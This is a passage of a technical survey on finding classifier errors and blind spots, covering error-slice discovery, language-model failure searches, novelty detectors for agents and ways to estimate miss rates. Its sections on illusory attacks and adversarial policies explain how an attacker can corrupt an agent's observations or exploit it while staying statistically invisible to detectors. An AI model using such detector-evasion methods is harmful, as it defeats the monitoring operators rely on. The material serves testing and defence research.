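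Adversarial-distance search had the highest average SDR on all three datasets. On the cats and dogs, it found four times as many errors as predicted in the first 20 checks and more than twice as many after 50, while the other searches found about as many as predicted. The errors were mostly dogs with light fur or on light backgrounds, which is consistent with the classifier having been trained without black cats. The classifier was about as confident on the images this search chose as on a random selection, but it made more errors on them. Checking the images with the lowest confidence still found more errors in total than adversarial-distance search did.

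The falling SDR suggests that the method works best at the start of a search. *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors* (Bennette, Dufek and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to any numerical data by basing the attack on the gradients of a neural network trained to imitate the classifier. On a set of speech sounds, the SDR quickly rose to about 2 and stayed there. Facility-location search eventually reached the same level but started slowly, because its regression has no pattern to learn until the search finds a mistake. The paper suggests using adversarial distance for the first checks and then switching to a search that learns from the labels, but doesn't test this. It also warns that imitating the classifier will be harder for data with many features.

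The 2020 experiment also tested whether searches get stuck in one place, as Bansal and Weld had feared. Bennette and colleagues computed the average distance from each image in the pool to the nearest image checked, and it was similar for every method, including the bandit. This is weak evidence that the searches don't get stuck, because the measure includes every image checked, and a search could spread its checks widely but still find its mistakes in one spot. The distances were also computed from raw pixels, so two photos of white dogs can count as far apart.

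### Why a high SDR doesn't prove overconfidence

Bennette and colleagues prove that if a large random sample of cases has an expected SDR above 1, then at some level of confidence the model is right less often than that confidence implies. If the model were right at least as often as its confidence implies at every level, the expected number of errors could not exceed the predicted number, so the expected SDR could not exceed 1.

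The theorem requires cases to be picked at random, which a search deliberately doesn't do. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, all with 90% confidence, and 100 of them are wrong, so it is perfectly calibrated. Suppose also that the 100 wrong answers are exactly the ones about white dogs, and a search learns to look for white dogs. It checks 50 and finds 50 errors where the confidence predicts 5, which gives an SDR of 10. The model's confidence is right on average, but it is overconfident about white dogs and underconfident about everything else.

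Bennette and colleagues accept that their search almost certainly breaks the theorem's assumption, and say only that a high SDR suggests overconfidence. A high SDR from a search can still reveal a blind spot that a calibration check over the whole pool would hide, and adjusting the confidence for all cases together wouldn't remove that blind spot.

### When the oracle is wrong

Most of these experiments used the dataset's labels as the oracle's answers, so the oracle never erred. Human labellers do err, and their errors matter a great deal when the mistakes being searched for are rare. If 5% of the answers in a pool are wrong and a labeller errs on 5% of cases, then in 1,000 random checks the labeller would report about 48 real mistakes and wrongly mark about 48 correct answers as mistakes.

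Dong and colleagues tested several searches with oracles that gave wrong labels up to 30% of the time. Their own method trains a second network on the labels collected so far and sends the oracle the cases on which the two models disagree. With 30% of the labels wrong, it identified about 320 mistakes, while coverage search identified fewer than 200. When they had several labellers check each case without increasing the total number of labels, the searches covered only a third as many cases and found fewer mistakes. A compromise that needs fewer labels would be to seek further opinions only on the cases that the first labeller calls mistakes. This would remove most of the false finds but would not recover the real mistakes that the first labeller missed.

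### Looking for whole groups of errors

Much recent work searches for error slices, which are similar to blind spots. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as a group that is as coherent as possible and whose average loss exceeds the whole population's by some margin. Finding slices this way takes labelled data that the model hasn't trained on, since a deep network makes few mistakes on its training data. So these methods help a tester understand known errors, but they don't solve the problem of which cases to label.

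They also can't find a group that the labelled data leave out. *HiBug2* (2025) tries to predict such groups. It describes each known slice with tags and replaces one tag with the most similar alternative, so a failure on stop signs in snow might suggest looking at stop signs in hail. It also has a GPT model propose slices from a description of the task. Both methods produce guesses about where to look, and someone still has to label images that fit them.

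Tests of these methods are becoming more realistic. *GH-ESD* (2025) looks for slices in object detection, where a model may fail on one object in an otherwise easy photo. It generates hypotheses about what goes wrong and verifies them with a model that handles both images and text. Earlier benchmarks mostly relied on artificial correlations, so the researchers had experts annotate slices from real failures of several detectors.

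Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, also use an oracle, but the true labels are already known and the oracle instead says whether a case belongs to a particular slice. On a collection of toxic and harmless comments, a carefully tuned neural network learned to recognise one slice with 85.8% accuracy from 250 of 12,504 available answers. A simpler classifier needed 1,000 answers to reach 83.0%. Slices about identity, such as comments that mention women or Christians, were easy to learn from a few hundred answers. Slices defined by readers' reactions, such as sadness, were much harder, probably because they have no shared vocabulary. Success again depends on the assumption that the features are informative, since a real slice can be hard to find with the features at hand.

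### Searches for language models

Language models can answer any number of questions, so the pool can be enormous. In *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, Song, Ding and colleagues (2025) search 28.8 million Wikipedia paragraphs for facts that a model gets wrong. They start with 40 random paragraphs and have GPT-4o write questions about each. If the model gets more than half of a paragraph's questions wrong, the search moves on to similar paragraphs. The search drops a starting point if the paragraphs reached from there are easy for the model.

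The questions found this way had an average error rate of 0.38 across the models tested, compared with 0.30 for an earlier method called AutoBencher. Labelling took little work because each question came with an answer from the paragraph, and five students who checked 1,000 questions found every answer correct. But Bansal and Weld's objection applies here too. A search that follows similarity will find many versions of the same gap, and it may never reach one far from all 40 starting paragraphs.

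Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, deal with repetition by limiting the credit for each kind of failure. If a search has found $K$ kinds of failure, with $n_k$ examples of kind $k$, its utility is

$$U = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \min\{n_k, m\}$$

With a cap of $m = 5$, twenty examples of one failure earn 5, while five examples each of four failures earn 20. This utility is hard to maximise directly, so it only guides the design. The search uses a bandit formula much like Lakkaraju and colleagues' to choose between exploring new topics and writing variations on questions the model got wrong. It generates its own questions instead of drawing them from a pool, and it uses web searches and code to establish the right answers. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, go further and train one model to generate questions about images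 that another model will answer wrongly.

Choosing which cases to check is a separate problem from deciding when to stop checking. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second problem by bounding the chance that the next test will reveal a new kind of failure.

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) gives the best recent evidence that failures cluster even when nobody has planted them. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that looks safe after five answers may still produce a harmful one later. Broadwater and Broadwater gave two small models 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark and collected five answers to each. They trained a classifier on those results to predict which of the apparently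 safe prompts would fail in a separate run of 150 answers.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with no failure in 5 answers | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Share of these that failed within 150 answers | 16.0% | 3.8% |
| Share among the 10% ranked most risky | 40.8% | 7.1% |
| Improvement over random choice | 2.54 times | 1.87 times |

A much simpler rule, which ranked each prompt by how many of its 20 nearest neighbours in meaning had already failed, did nearly as well, beating random choice by factors of 2.31 and 1.82. One would expect this if failures cluster and a prompt's wording shows where. Broadwater and Broadwater never trained the classifier on a prompt with the same intent as one it had to rank, so near copies can't explain its success. The clusters are loose, though. Even in the tenth of prompts ranked riskiest for Qwen, most produced no failure in 150 answers, and that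 tenth contained only a quarter of the hidden failures. The failures are also uncertain, because they were identified by an automatic judge whose verdicts matched a human rater's on only 80% of a sample of 200 answers.

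## Searching for blind spots in agents that act over time

A tester can't simply collect an agent's inputs in advance, because those inputs depend on its policy, the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. If a self-driving car stays in its lane when it should have pulled over, its next camera image shows a scene that a more careful driver would not have seen.

Time also adds new ways for an input to be novel. Each image may look ordinary but arrive late, or a small error may repeat until the car leaves the road. The harm from a miss depends on what the agent does next, so a flag that comes too late to change the agent's action is no better than a miss.

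### Different situations that look identical to the agent

Ramakrishnan and colleagues give the example of a car trained in a simulator that has no emergency vehicles. The car's representation of the road has no feature for an ambulance, so it treats a road with an ambulance and a road without one as the same state, and confidently keeps driving in both. More training in the simulator wouldn't help, because the two roads require different actions and the car can choose only one action for that state.

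To find such states, the agent needs an oracle that can tell the real situations apart. A single "unacceptable" verdict proves that a state is a blind spot, but a state could still be unsafe after any number of "acceptable" verdicts. If one in 100 of the situations that look the same to the agent contains an ambulance, 50 random checks will all come back "acceptable" about 60% of the time.

The labels also depend on how the oracle gives feedback. With corrections, the agent drives and the oracle interrupts when an action is unacceptable. With demonstrations, the oracle drives, and the software marks a possible blind spot wherever the agent would have acted differently. Many of these marks are wrong because different actions, such as slowing down and changing lanes, may both be fine. The oracle can review the mismatches afterwards and clear the harmless ones, but this takes more work.

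Ramakrishnan and colleagues turn the labels into a map of likely blind spots:

1. Collect all the labels for each state that came up.
2. Estimate which of these states are blind spots with the Dawid-Skene algorithm. It starts from the average label in each state, uses these averages to estimate how often each kind of state produces each label, reweights the labels accordingly, and repeats until the estimates settle. For corrections, the software rules out "unacceptable" labels in safe states.
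3. Train a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict blind spots from the features the agent does have. Blind spots are rare, so the training data repeats them.
4. Set the threshold so that the share of held-out states flagged matches the share of blind spots in the training data.

The third step works only if blind spots correlate with something the agent observes. For example, a car with no feature for ambulances may still detect a large vehicle.

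The experiments used two simple games and simulated oracles. In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle towards falling fruit, but in the "real" version some of the fruit is bad, and the agent loses 100 points for being directly under it. In FlappyBird, the agent loses 100 points for flying high near a copper pipe. The agent can't tell bad fruit from good or copper from steel.

On Catcher, the oracle objected only to costly actions, and the maps were scored on states that its feedback had not covered. The map built from corrections had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.520, compared with 0.274 for demonstrations and 0.152 for reviewed demonstrations. An expert moves away from bad fruit early, so demonstrations contain almost no labels from the dangerous states near it. Corrections do include those states, because they are given as the agent follows its own path into danger.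 Direct verdicts on randomly chosen states gave 0.700, but a person would rarely give feedback that way.

The agent then used its map to decide when to ask the oracle for help. These are the FlappyBird results with a similarly lenient oracle:

| Source of the map | Reward | How often the agent asked |
|---|---|---|
| None, never asks | −316 | 0% |
| Reviewed demonstrations | −373 | 5% |
| Demonstrations | −186 | 23% |
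| Corrections | −125 | 14% |
| None, always asks | 13 | 100% |

Reviewing the demonstrations made the labels more accurate, but the agent performed worse. The review marked the early states in which the expert flew low as safe, so the agent didn't ask for help there, flew high and ended up in danger. Without the review, the agent asked for help too often, but that kept it out of danger. Even with the map built from corrections, the agent earned far less reward than it did by always asking.

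A novelty detector that reads the same state as the agent can't find this kind of blind spot. It computes its score from the state, so the road with the ambulance and the road without it get the same score, and any threshold flags both or neither. If nothing else differs between them, the AUROC is 0.5. A better scoring method or more training data from the simulator won't change that. A search that varies only the features the detector reads won't either, because none of them represents an ambulance.

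The blind-spot map gets around this only because the oracle supplies information from outside. It still can't separate the two roads, so the agent has to ask for help on both. The oracle could be a person or, as Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest, a machine with different sensors, since lidar can measure shape but not colour, which a camera records.

### Novelty that a single step doesn't reveal

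A sequence of states can reveal novelty that a single state doesn't. For example, other cars might pull over for the ambulance in a way the simulator's cars never did. Many detectors for agents therefore check transitions between states. The best known, PEDM, trains several networks to predict the next state from the current state and action, and uses the prediction error as the novelty score.

Researchers were slow to build common tests for such detectors. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021) pointed out that image classification had benchmarks for novelty detection, but reinforcement learning, the usual way of training agents by reward, did not. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) objected that the early benchmarks mostly used noise that was independent from one step to the next, or constant changes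 such as altered gravity. By contrast, a smudge on a camera lens causes a series of related errors.

They imitated this with noise in which each value depends on an earlier one, for example

$$Y_t = \phi Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is fresh random noise and $\phi$ controls how much of the last error carries over. The agents trained with uncorrelated noise. At a random point in each test run, the noise became correlated but stayed equally strong, so only its pattern over time was new.

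PEDM did little better than guessing, with an average AUROC of 0.59 when the noise affected the observations and 0.57 when it affected the state itself. Nasvytis and colleagues' own detector, DEXTER, computes hundreds of statistics from the last 10 observations. It had the best AUROC in 28 of these 30 tests.

For sudden, severe changes, the order was mostly reversed. The table shows results for CartPole, in which the agent moves a cart to balance a pole. Runs lasted about 200 steps.

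| Change | AUROC, PEDM | AUROC, DEXTER | Steps to alarm, PEDM | Steps to alarm, DEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium observation noise becomes correlated | 0.60 | 0.89 | 133 | 13 |
| Minor noise in the actions | 0.66 | 0.75 | 76 | 42 |
| Severe noise in the actions | 0.98 | 0.55 | 2 | 69 |
| Severe outside force | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1 | 200 |

For the alarm times, both detectors added up their scores over the run with a method called CUSUM:

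$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + A_t - \bar A)$$

Here $A_t$ is the score at step $t$ and $\bar A$ is its average in familiar runs. A score 0.1 above average means little at one step, but over 50 such steps the excess adds up to 5. Adding up the excess didn't fix PEDM's failure on the correlated noise, because its scores barely rose.

Much simpler statistics may be enough. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses only two per window: the average and a measure of how close the latest value is to the earlier ones. It matched or beat DEXTER in 7 of 12 tests with noisy observations and beat it in 10 of 12 with noisy states. Training took about 2 seconds instead of 20 minutes. The paper does not explain why the detector catches correlated noise without measuring correlation. The closeness measure probably reflects correlation indirectly, because it adds up squared differences between values.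 When $\phi = 0.95$, the expected squared difference between neighbouring values is a twentieth of that for uncorrelated noise of the same strength.

These tests compare scores from before and after the change within one run, which can mislead. Mittag and colleagues found that some detectors' scores rise during a run even if nothing is wrong. When they labelled the last two-thirds of ordinary runs as novel, one detector got an AUROC of 0.812, although nothing had changed in those runs. They therefore compare each score with the score at the same step of a matching run without the change, which lowered that detector's average from 0.901 to 0.539. DEXTER's lead probably isn't due to such drift. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) repeated the check on ordinary runs with more detectors,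 and DEXTER passed it while PEDM did not.

Even with matched runs, all eight detectors in the original benchmark, which used a simulated lunar lander, did poorly on two kinds of novelty. When observations arrived up to 10 steps late, the best AUROC was 0.697. A delayed observation is an ordinary state from a moment earlier, so a detector that examines states one at a time can't tell that anything has changed. When the lander's motion changed only on steps that fired the main engine, the best AUROC was 0.636.

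The later study covered 15 detectors and six tasks. Its new detector compares how well one model predicts each step forwards with how well another predicts it backwards. The comparison added nothing, and the researchers recommend using the forward model alone. Averaging the score over the last 20 steps raised the AUROC at medium severity from 0.929 to 0.969, but the alarm came after 6.2 steps instead of 2.2. The overall AUROC of 0.958 makes the new detector look better than it is, because it covers only the four kinds of change that the researchers could scale reliably in every task. It excludes late observations, for which the detector's AUROC was only about 0.68 on the two tasks that included them.

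A detector with a good AUROC can also raise its alarm late. PEDM had the best average AUROC in the lunar lander benchmark, yet took an average of 272 steps to raise an alarm, out of a possible 334. Its threshold was the highest score on held-out familiar data, which few novel steps exceeded. In the later study, the threshold let through 95% of familiar steps, and PEDM's average delay was 12.5 steps. But flagging 5% of familiar steps means about 25 false alarms in an ordinary run of 500 steps. Short delays are also less impressive at that rate, since a detector that flagged 5% of steps at random would raise its first alarm after about 20 steps. Nasvytis and colleagues avoid this by setting the false alarm rate per run, at 1%.

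### Attacks that keep the sequence ordinary

Longer windows help only if the novelty leaves a trace in the observations. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who alters an agent's observations and tries to leave no trace. Most attacks on agents, like those on single images, limit the size of each change, but the altered observations can still contradict one another. A pole might seem to jump from one side to the other in a way no real pole could, and a detector that predicts the next state can detect the jump.

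Franzmeyer and colleagues limit how detectable the whole sequence is instead. Let $\tau$ be a sequence of observations and actions, $\rho(\tau)$ its probability in normal operation and $\rho_\nu(\tau)$ its probability under the attack $\nu$. The attacker tries to lower the agent's reward as far as possible while satisfying

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_\nu) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\rho}\left[\log\frac{\rho(\tau)}{\rho_\nu(\tau)}\right] \le \varepsilon$$

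The left-hand side is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how well the best possible statistical test could distinguish the two cases. If it is zero, no test can do better than guessing, and Franzmeyer and colleagues call this a perfect illusory attack.

Suppose a road is icy on one day in three. An attacker who always reports the opposite makes it appear icy on two days in three, which a detector will eventually flag. A perfect illusory attacker reports "dry" on every icy day and "icy" on half of the dry days. The road still appears icy on one day in three, but the report is wrong on two days in three.

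The same idea works in CartPole. The pole starts with a slight lean, equally likely to be left or right. The attacker shows the agent the mirror image, so the agent pushes the wrong way. From then on, the attacker uses the laws of motion to work out how this imaginary pole would respond to each push, and shows the agent the result. The agent receives a normal record of a balanced pole while the real one falls over.

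Franzmeyer and colleagues also trained $\varepsilon$-illusory attacks, which may deviate slightly from normal statistics. They tested both kinds against PEDM with CUSUM, set to flag about 3% of normal runs. For comparison, they also tested SA-MDP, an attack that limits only the size of each change. The table gives the agent's reward, with the share of runs flagged in brackets.

| Task | No attack | SA-MDP | $\varepsilon$-illusory | Perfect illusory |
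|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

Staying hidden usually limited the damage an attacker could do. In Hopper, where the agent controls a one-legged robot, the perfect attack removed less than a third of the reward.

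The results for the $\varepsilon$-illusory attacks are weaker evidence than they look. Training penalized the attacker when an observation differed from what the laws of motion predicted from the previous one, and PEDM measures nearly the same difference. The researchers also adjusted $\varepsilon$ to PEDM's sensitivity in each task. A detector that uses longer windows might catch these attacks. One that also flags unusually low scores might catch them too, because PEDM flagged 3.1% of normal runs in HalfCheetah but no attacked ones.

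Ten graduate students also watched videos of CartPole and Pendulum, where the task is to swing a pendulum upright, and said whether each showed the same system as an introductory video. They marked 81% of the SA-MDP videos as different, but only 32% of the $\varepsilon$-illusory ones, close to the 34% for unattacked videos. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the $\varepsilon$-illusory and unattacked videos.

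The perfect attack works against any detector that reads only observations and actions, because their sequences have the same distribution with and without the attack. Such a detector flags attacked runs exactly as often as normal ones, as the last column of the table shows to within sampling error. To do better, a detector needs information that the attacker doesn't control, such as a second sensor or a reliable measurement of how well the task is going. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the agent has no such measurement and that the attacker knows the laws of motion. Faults and weather are unlikely to leave the distribution unchanged, but an ambulance does if nothing the car observes ever depends on it.

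### Opponents as a search tool

When other agents share the environment, a tester can search for blind spots without tampering with the sensors. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained one simulated robot to beat another, the victim, through its movements alone, so the victim observed only things that could really happen. They froze the victim's policy, which turned the two-player game into an ordinary training problem for the opponent. The opponent got a reward for winning and had no access to the victim's internals. It trained for less than 3% as many steps as the victim had.

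In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of the time. The trained opponent never stood up, but it won 86% of the time by lying on the ground in positions that made the runner move badly. When Gleave and colleagues hid the opponent's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time, so the opponent hadn't been winning by physically blocking it. In a sumo game, where falling over means losing, the opponent learned to kneel in the middle of the ring, and one victim fell over in 88% of its attempts to tackle the opponent.

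Opponents that were merely strange exposed far fewer weaknesses. Robots that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time in both of these games, although the victims had never trained against anything like them. A tester who had tried only these two kinds of opponent would have concluded that the victims coped well with unfamiliar behaviour.

Gleave and colleagues looked for failures, not for a detector's misses. They found that the trained opponents produced unusual activity inside the victim's network, which suggests that a detector could catch them, but they didn't set a threshold and count the misses. An opponent can also learn to be less conspicuous. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (2023) lets the attacker limit how far the victim's states drift from the usual ones, and its opponents were much stealthier at the same win rate in simulated sumo. To find misses, a tester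 could reward the opponent only when the victim fails and the detector raises no alarm.

An opponent trained to beat one victim may not be good at anything else. *SUB-PLAY* (2024) cites opponents that beat superhuman Go programs more than 77% of the time but lose to ordinary amateurs. An 86% win rate therefore doesn't estimate how often the runner would fail against the opponents it normally meets.

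*Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving* (2021) applies the same method to driving, training an adversary against cars whose policies are frozen. Failures are harder to interpret in this setting. Gleave and colleagues studied only games with a winner and a loser because even the best possible policy may be exploitable in a cooperative task such as driving. If an opponent swerves into a car that couldn't have avoided it, the crash doesn't reveal a blind spot, so the oracle has to check whether a different action would have prevented the crash.

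## Estimating how often the detector misses and what the search has not found

An engineer whose search has found 50 photos that the detector missed still doesn't know how often the detector will miss something on the road. She might want to know any of three quantities, and each requires different evidence.

| Quantity | What it measures | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | The share of novel inputs from a stated distribution $p$ that the detector fails to flag | Random draws from $p$, or weighted draws from another distribution |
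| Worst miss | The lowest novelty score of any novel input in a stated search space | Any search of that space |
| Chance of a new kind of miss | The probability that the next input from $p$ exposes a blind spot nobody has seen | Random draws from $p$, with every miss sorted into a kind |

These three quantities can differ widely. A detector might miss only one novel input in a million but rate that input as more familiar than every sign. Another might miss 5% of novel inputs, all of them white cats, and have no other blind spots left to discover. The SDR and the time needed to find a failure don't measure any of the three, because both depend on how the tester chose the cases.

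### Random draws

If the miss rate is $m$, the chance of seeing no misses in $n$ independent draws from $p$ is

$$(1-m)^n$$

With $m = 1\%$ and $n = 300$, this chance is 4.9%. So if 300 random novel inputs produce no miss, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. In general, the limit is about $3/n$.

This makes very low rates expensive to confirm. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a car company for which a single crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. To be 95% confident that the crash rate is below one in 100 million miles, the company would need about 300 million miles without a crash. With only 200 million, a car exactly at the limit would still have a 13.5% chance of a clean record. (The paper's appendix puts that chance above 50%, which is a slip.)

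A small sample with no failures rules out only high failure rates. Broadwater and Broadwater collected five answers to each prompt, and five harmless answers exclude only failure rates above about 45%. Many of their apparently safe prompts failed later, which is unsurprising with so few answers. Finding a few misses also leaves the rate uncertain. Ziegler and colleagues' original classifier missed 2 of 2,447 passages that described an injury, which is compatible with any miss rate from about 0.01% to 0.3%.

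The draws also have to be independent. Suppose the 300 images are 30 frames from each of 10 video clips, and the detector always treats frames from the same clip alike. The tester then has only 10 independent draws, and the limit rises from 1% to 26%.

### Drawing from where the misses are

When misses are rare, most random draws are wasted. Importance sampling draws from a different distribution $q$, one richer in misses, and corrects for the difference by weighting each miss:

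$$\hat m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbb{1}[x_i \text{ is a miss}]$$

An input that $q$ produces 50 times as often as $p$ does counts for a fiftieth of a miss.

Suppose a car's software cuts out anything that looks like a sign and passes it to the classifier. Of the objects it cuts out by mistake, 1% are round shop logos. The detector misses 20% of the logos and nothing else, so the miss rate is 0.2%. In 1,000 random draws from $p$, the tester expects two misses, and the estimated miss rate has a standard error of 0.14 percentage points.

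Now suppose the tester draws half of the 1,000 objects from the logos and half from everything else. She finds about 100 misses, each with a weight of $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$. The estimate is $100 \times 0.02/1{,}000$, which is again 0.2%, but the standard error is only 0.02 points. She would need about 55,000 labels to be as precise with random draws.

The estimate can be badly wrong if $q$ leaves out objects that the detector misses. Suppose that another 0.5% of the objects are balloons and the detector misses 60% of them, which raises the true miss rate from 0.2% to 0.5%. If the tester draws her non-logo objects from a photo library that has no balloons, the estimate is still 0.2%, with the same small standard error. More draws from $q$ would reduce the standard error but would not correct the estimate.

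The usual safeguard is to take some of the draws from $p$ itself. If a fifth of the 1,000 draws come from $p$, no weight can exceed 5, and the estimate is correct on average. But those 200 draws contain only one balloon on average, and 55% of the time they include no missed balloon, so the estimate stays near 0.2%, which is too low. When they include one, it adds 0.5 percentage points to the estimate.

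### Learning from weaker agents

A tester who already knew where the failures were could easily choose a good $q$. Uesato and colleagues proposed learning where they are from weaker versions of the same agent, which fail more often. They tested a simulated car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell over. The final humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes and had trained for fewer than 300,000, so its own falls were too few to learn from.

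Earlier in training, the agents had failed much more often. Uesato and colleagues trained a network on those episodes to predict the probability of failure $f(x)$ from the starting condition $x$, such as the shape of the track or the humanoid's initial pose. They prove that the best distribution to draw from, if $f$ is accurate, is

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$$

The square root is there because the same starting condition can lead to different outcomes. A condition with a 1% chance of failure gets a tenth of the extra weight of one that always fails, not a hundredth. The procedure is simple:

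1. Draw a starting condition from $p$, and keep it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$.
2. Run the agent from each condition kept. If it fails, record $1/\sqrt{f(x)}$, and otherwise record 0.
3. Average the recorded numbers, and multiply by the average of $\sqrt{f}$ over many fresh draws from $p$.

The last step takes little computation because it doesn't require running the agent. To find a failure rather than estimate a rate, the researchers drew 1,000 or 10,000 starting conditions, ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

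| Episodes needed | Car, random | Car, guided | Humanoid, random | Humanoid, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To find one failure (median of five agents) | 1,000 | 5 | 110,000 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate to within a factor of 3, with 95% confidence | 11,000 | 750 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The median saving in finding a failure was 198-fold for the car and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. The saving in estimating the failure rate was much smaller, nearly 15-fold for the car and 34-fold for the humanoid. A search can stop at the first failure, but a rate estimate has to cover every common way of failing.

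The guided estimates also helped choose between agents. Of 50 versions of the humanoid, 36 never failed under random testing, so the tester could not rank them. The guided estimates identified a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would be expected to select.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that if the network underestimates the risk of some conditions, the estimate will often be too low. They argue that their network covered the failures well, since badly undersampled failures would have made the estimates vary wildly. But the estimates in the balloon example don't vary wildly either, so their argument is persuasive only because they had also measured the true rates, with 5 million random episodes for the car and 20 million for the humanoid. A tester who could run millions of random episodes wouldn't need importance sampling.

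The method also assumes that the weaker agents fail in similar ways to the final one. Someone testing a novelty detector could get a weaker version by raising the threshold, which makes misses common enough to learn from. But inputs that score just below a high threshold may have little in common with those that score below the real one.

### Active testing

Importance sampling also works on a fixed pool of unlabelled cases. In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) estimate a model's average loss over $N$ cases by labelling only $M$ of them. For a detector, the loss could be 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. If the pool holds ordinary camera images, the average loss is the share of all images that are misses. Dividing it by the share of images that are novel gives the miss rate.

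A second model, the surrogate, predicts the loss on each case, and the tester draws cases with probability proportional to the prediction. The estimate is

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m \ell_m, \qquad v_m = 1 + \left(\frac{u_m}{q_m} - 1\right)\frac{N-M}{N-m}$$

where $\ell_m$ is the loss on the $m$th case drawn, $q_m$ is the probability with which the tester drew it, and $u_m$ is the probability it would have had under random sampling. At that point $N-m+1$ cases remain, so $u_m = 1/(N-m+1)$. If $q_m = u_m$, the weight is 1. A case that was twice as likely as that gets a weight of about a half when $M$ is small. If the tester labels the whole pool, every weight is 1, because there is nothing left to correct for.

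The tester can base the selection probabilities on all the labels so far without biasing the estimate, as long as the tester records those probabilities and every remaining case has some chance of selection. Kossen and colleagues set a minimum probability for every case, so a bad surrogate can't produce enormous weights.

The best surrogates tested for large image classifiers were groups of separately trained networks. With these, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on CIFAR-10 and on a set of clothing photos, and about half as many on CIFAR-100. Choosing what to label by the model's own uncertainty can do worse than random sampling, as it did for a network trained on only 250 clothing photos. This approach predicts low losses for confident mistakes, so the tester rarely samples the cases that matter most. The separately trained networks caught most of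 these cases because they made different mistakes.

For language models, retraining the surrogate after every label would take too much computation. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) instead gave a language model a few labelled examples in its prompt and used it as the surrogate throughout. A model with 7 billion parameters could guide the testing of one with 70 billion. The typical error of the estimate was 32% lower than with random sampling. The method was less reliable at estimating the error of a single run. Intervals designed to cover the true estimation error 95% of the time did so 88% of the time. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) extends the approach to generative tasks.

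Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, add guesses from a strong outside model. They replace the loss $\ell_m$ in the formula with

$$\ell_m - \lambda(\tilde\ell_m - \bar\ell)$$

Here $\tilde\ell_m$ is what the loss would be if the outside model's answer were correct, $\bar\ell$ is the average of these values over the whole pool, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the correction. The correction averages zero over the pool, so wrong answers can't bias the estimate if $\lambda$ is fixed in advance. Good answers make the estimate more precise by canceling much of the variation between cases.

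On their two image datasets, ordinary active testing was less accurate than random sampling because the surrogate predicted the losses poorly. The new method was usually more accurate than both. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues also prove that their confidence intervals are valid for large samples, as long as each remaining case's probability of being drawn never falls below a fixed fraction of its probability under random sampling. A $q$ that never draws balloons violates this condition.

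### The worst miss

A search gives only an upper bound on the score of the worst miss. If the lowest-scoring novel image it finds has a score of 0.04, the worst miss scores 0.04 or less. As with MinRank, more searching can only lower that number. Showing that no novel input scores below some value would take a mathematical proof about the detector or a check of every input in the search space.

Random draws help little here, because after 300 draws with no miss, up to about 1% of novel inputs could still be misses, and their scores could be as low as the detector can produce.

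### Good-Turing estimates

Suppose a tester checks 1,000 random novel images and finds 30 misses. Twelve are white cats, nine are pink balloons, five are shop logos, and the other four are each the only one of their kind. The miss rate is about 3%. The tester also wants to know how likely the next image is to reveal a new kind of miss.

She can find out by pretending that each image in turn was the last one tested. If it was a white cat, the other 999 images already included white cats, so it would have revealed nothing new. It would have revealed a new kind only if it was one of the four that appeared once. So 4 of the 1,000 images would have been surprises, and the estimated chance of a new kind on the next draw is 0.4%:

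$$\hat U = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

where $f_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. This is the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War.

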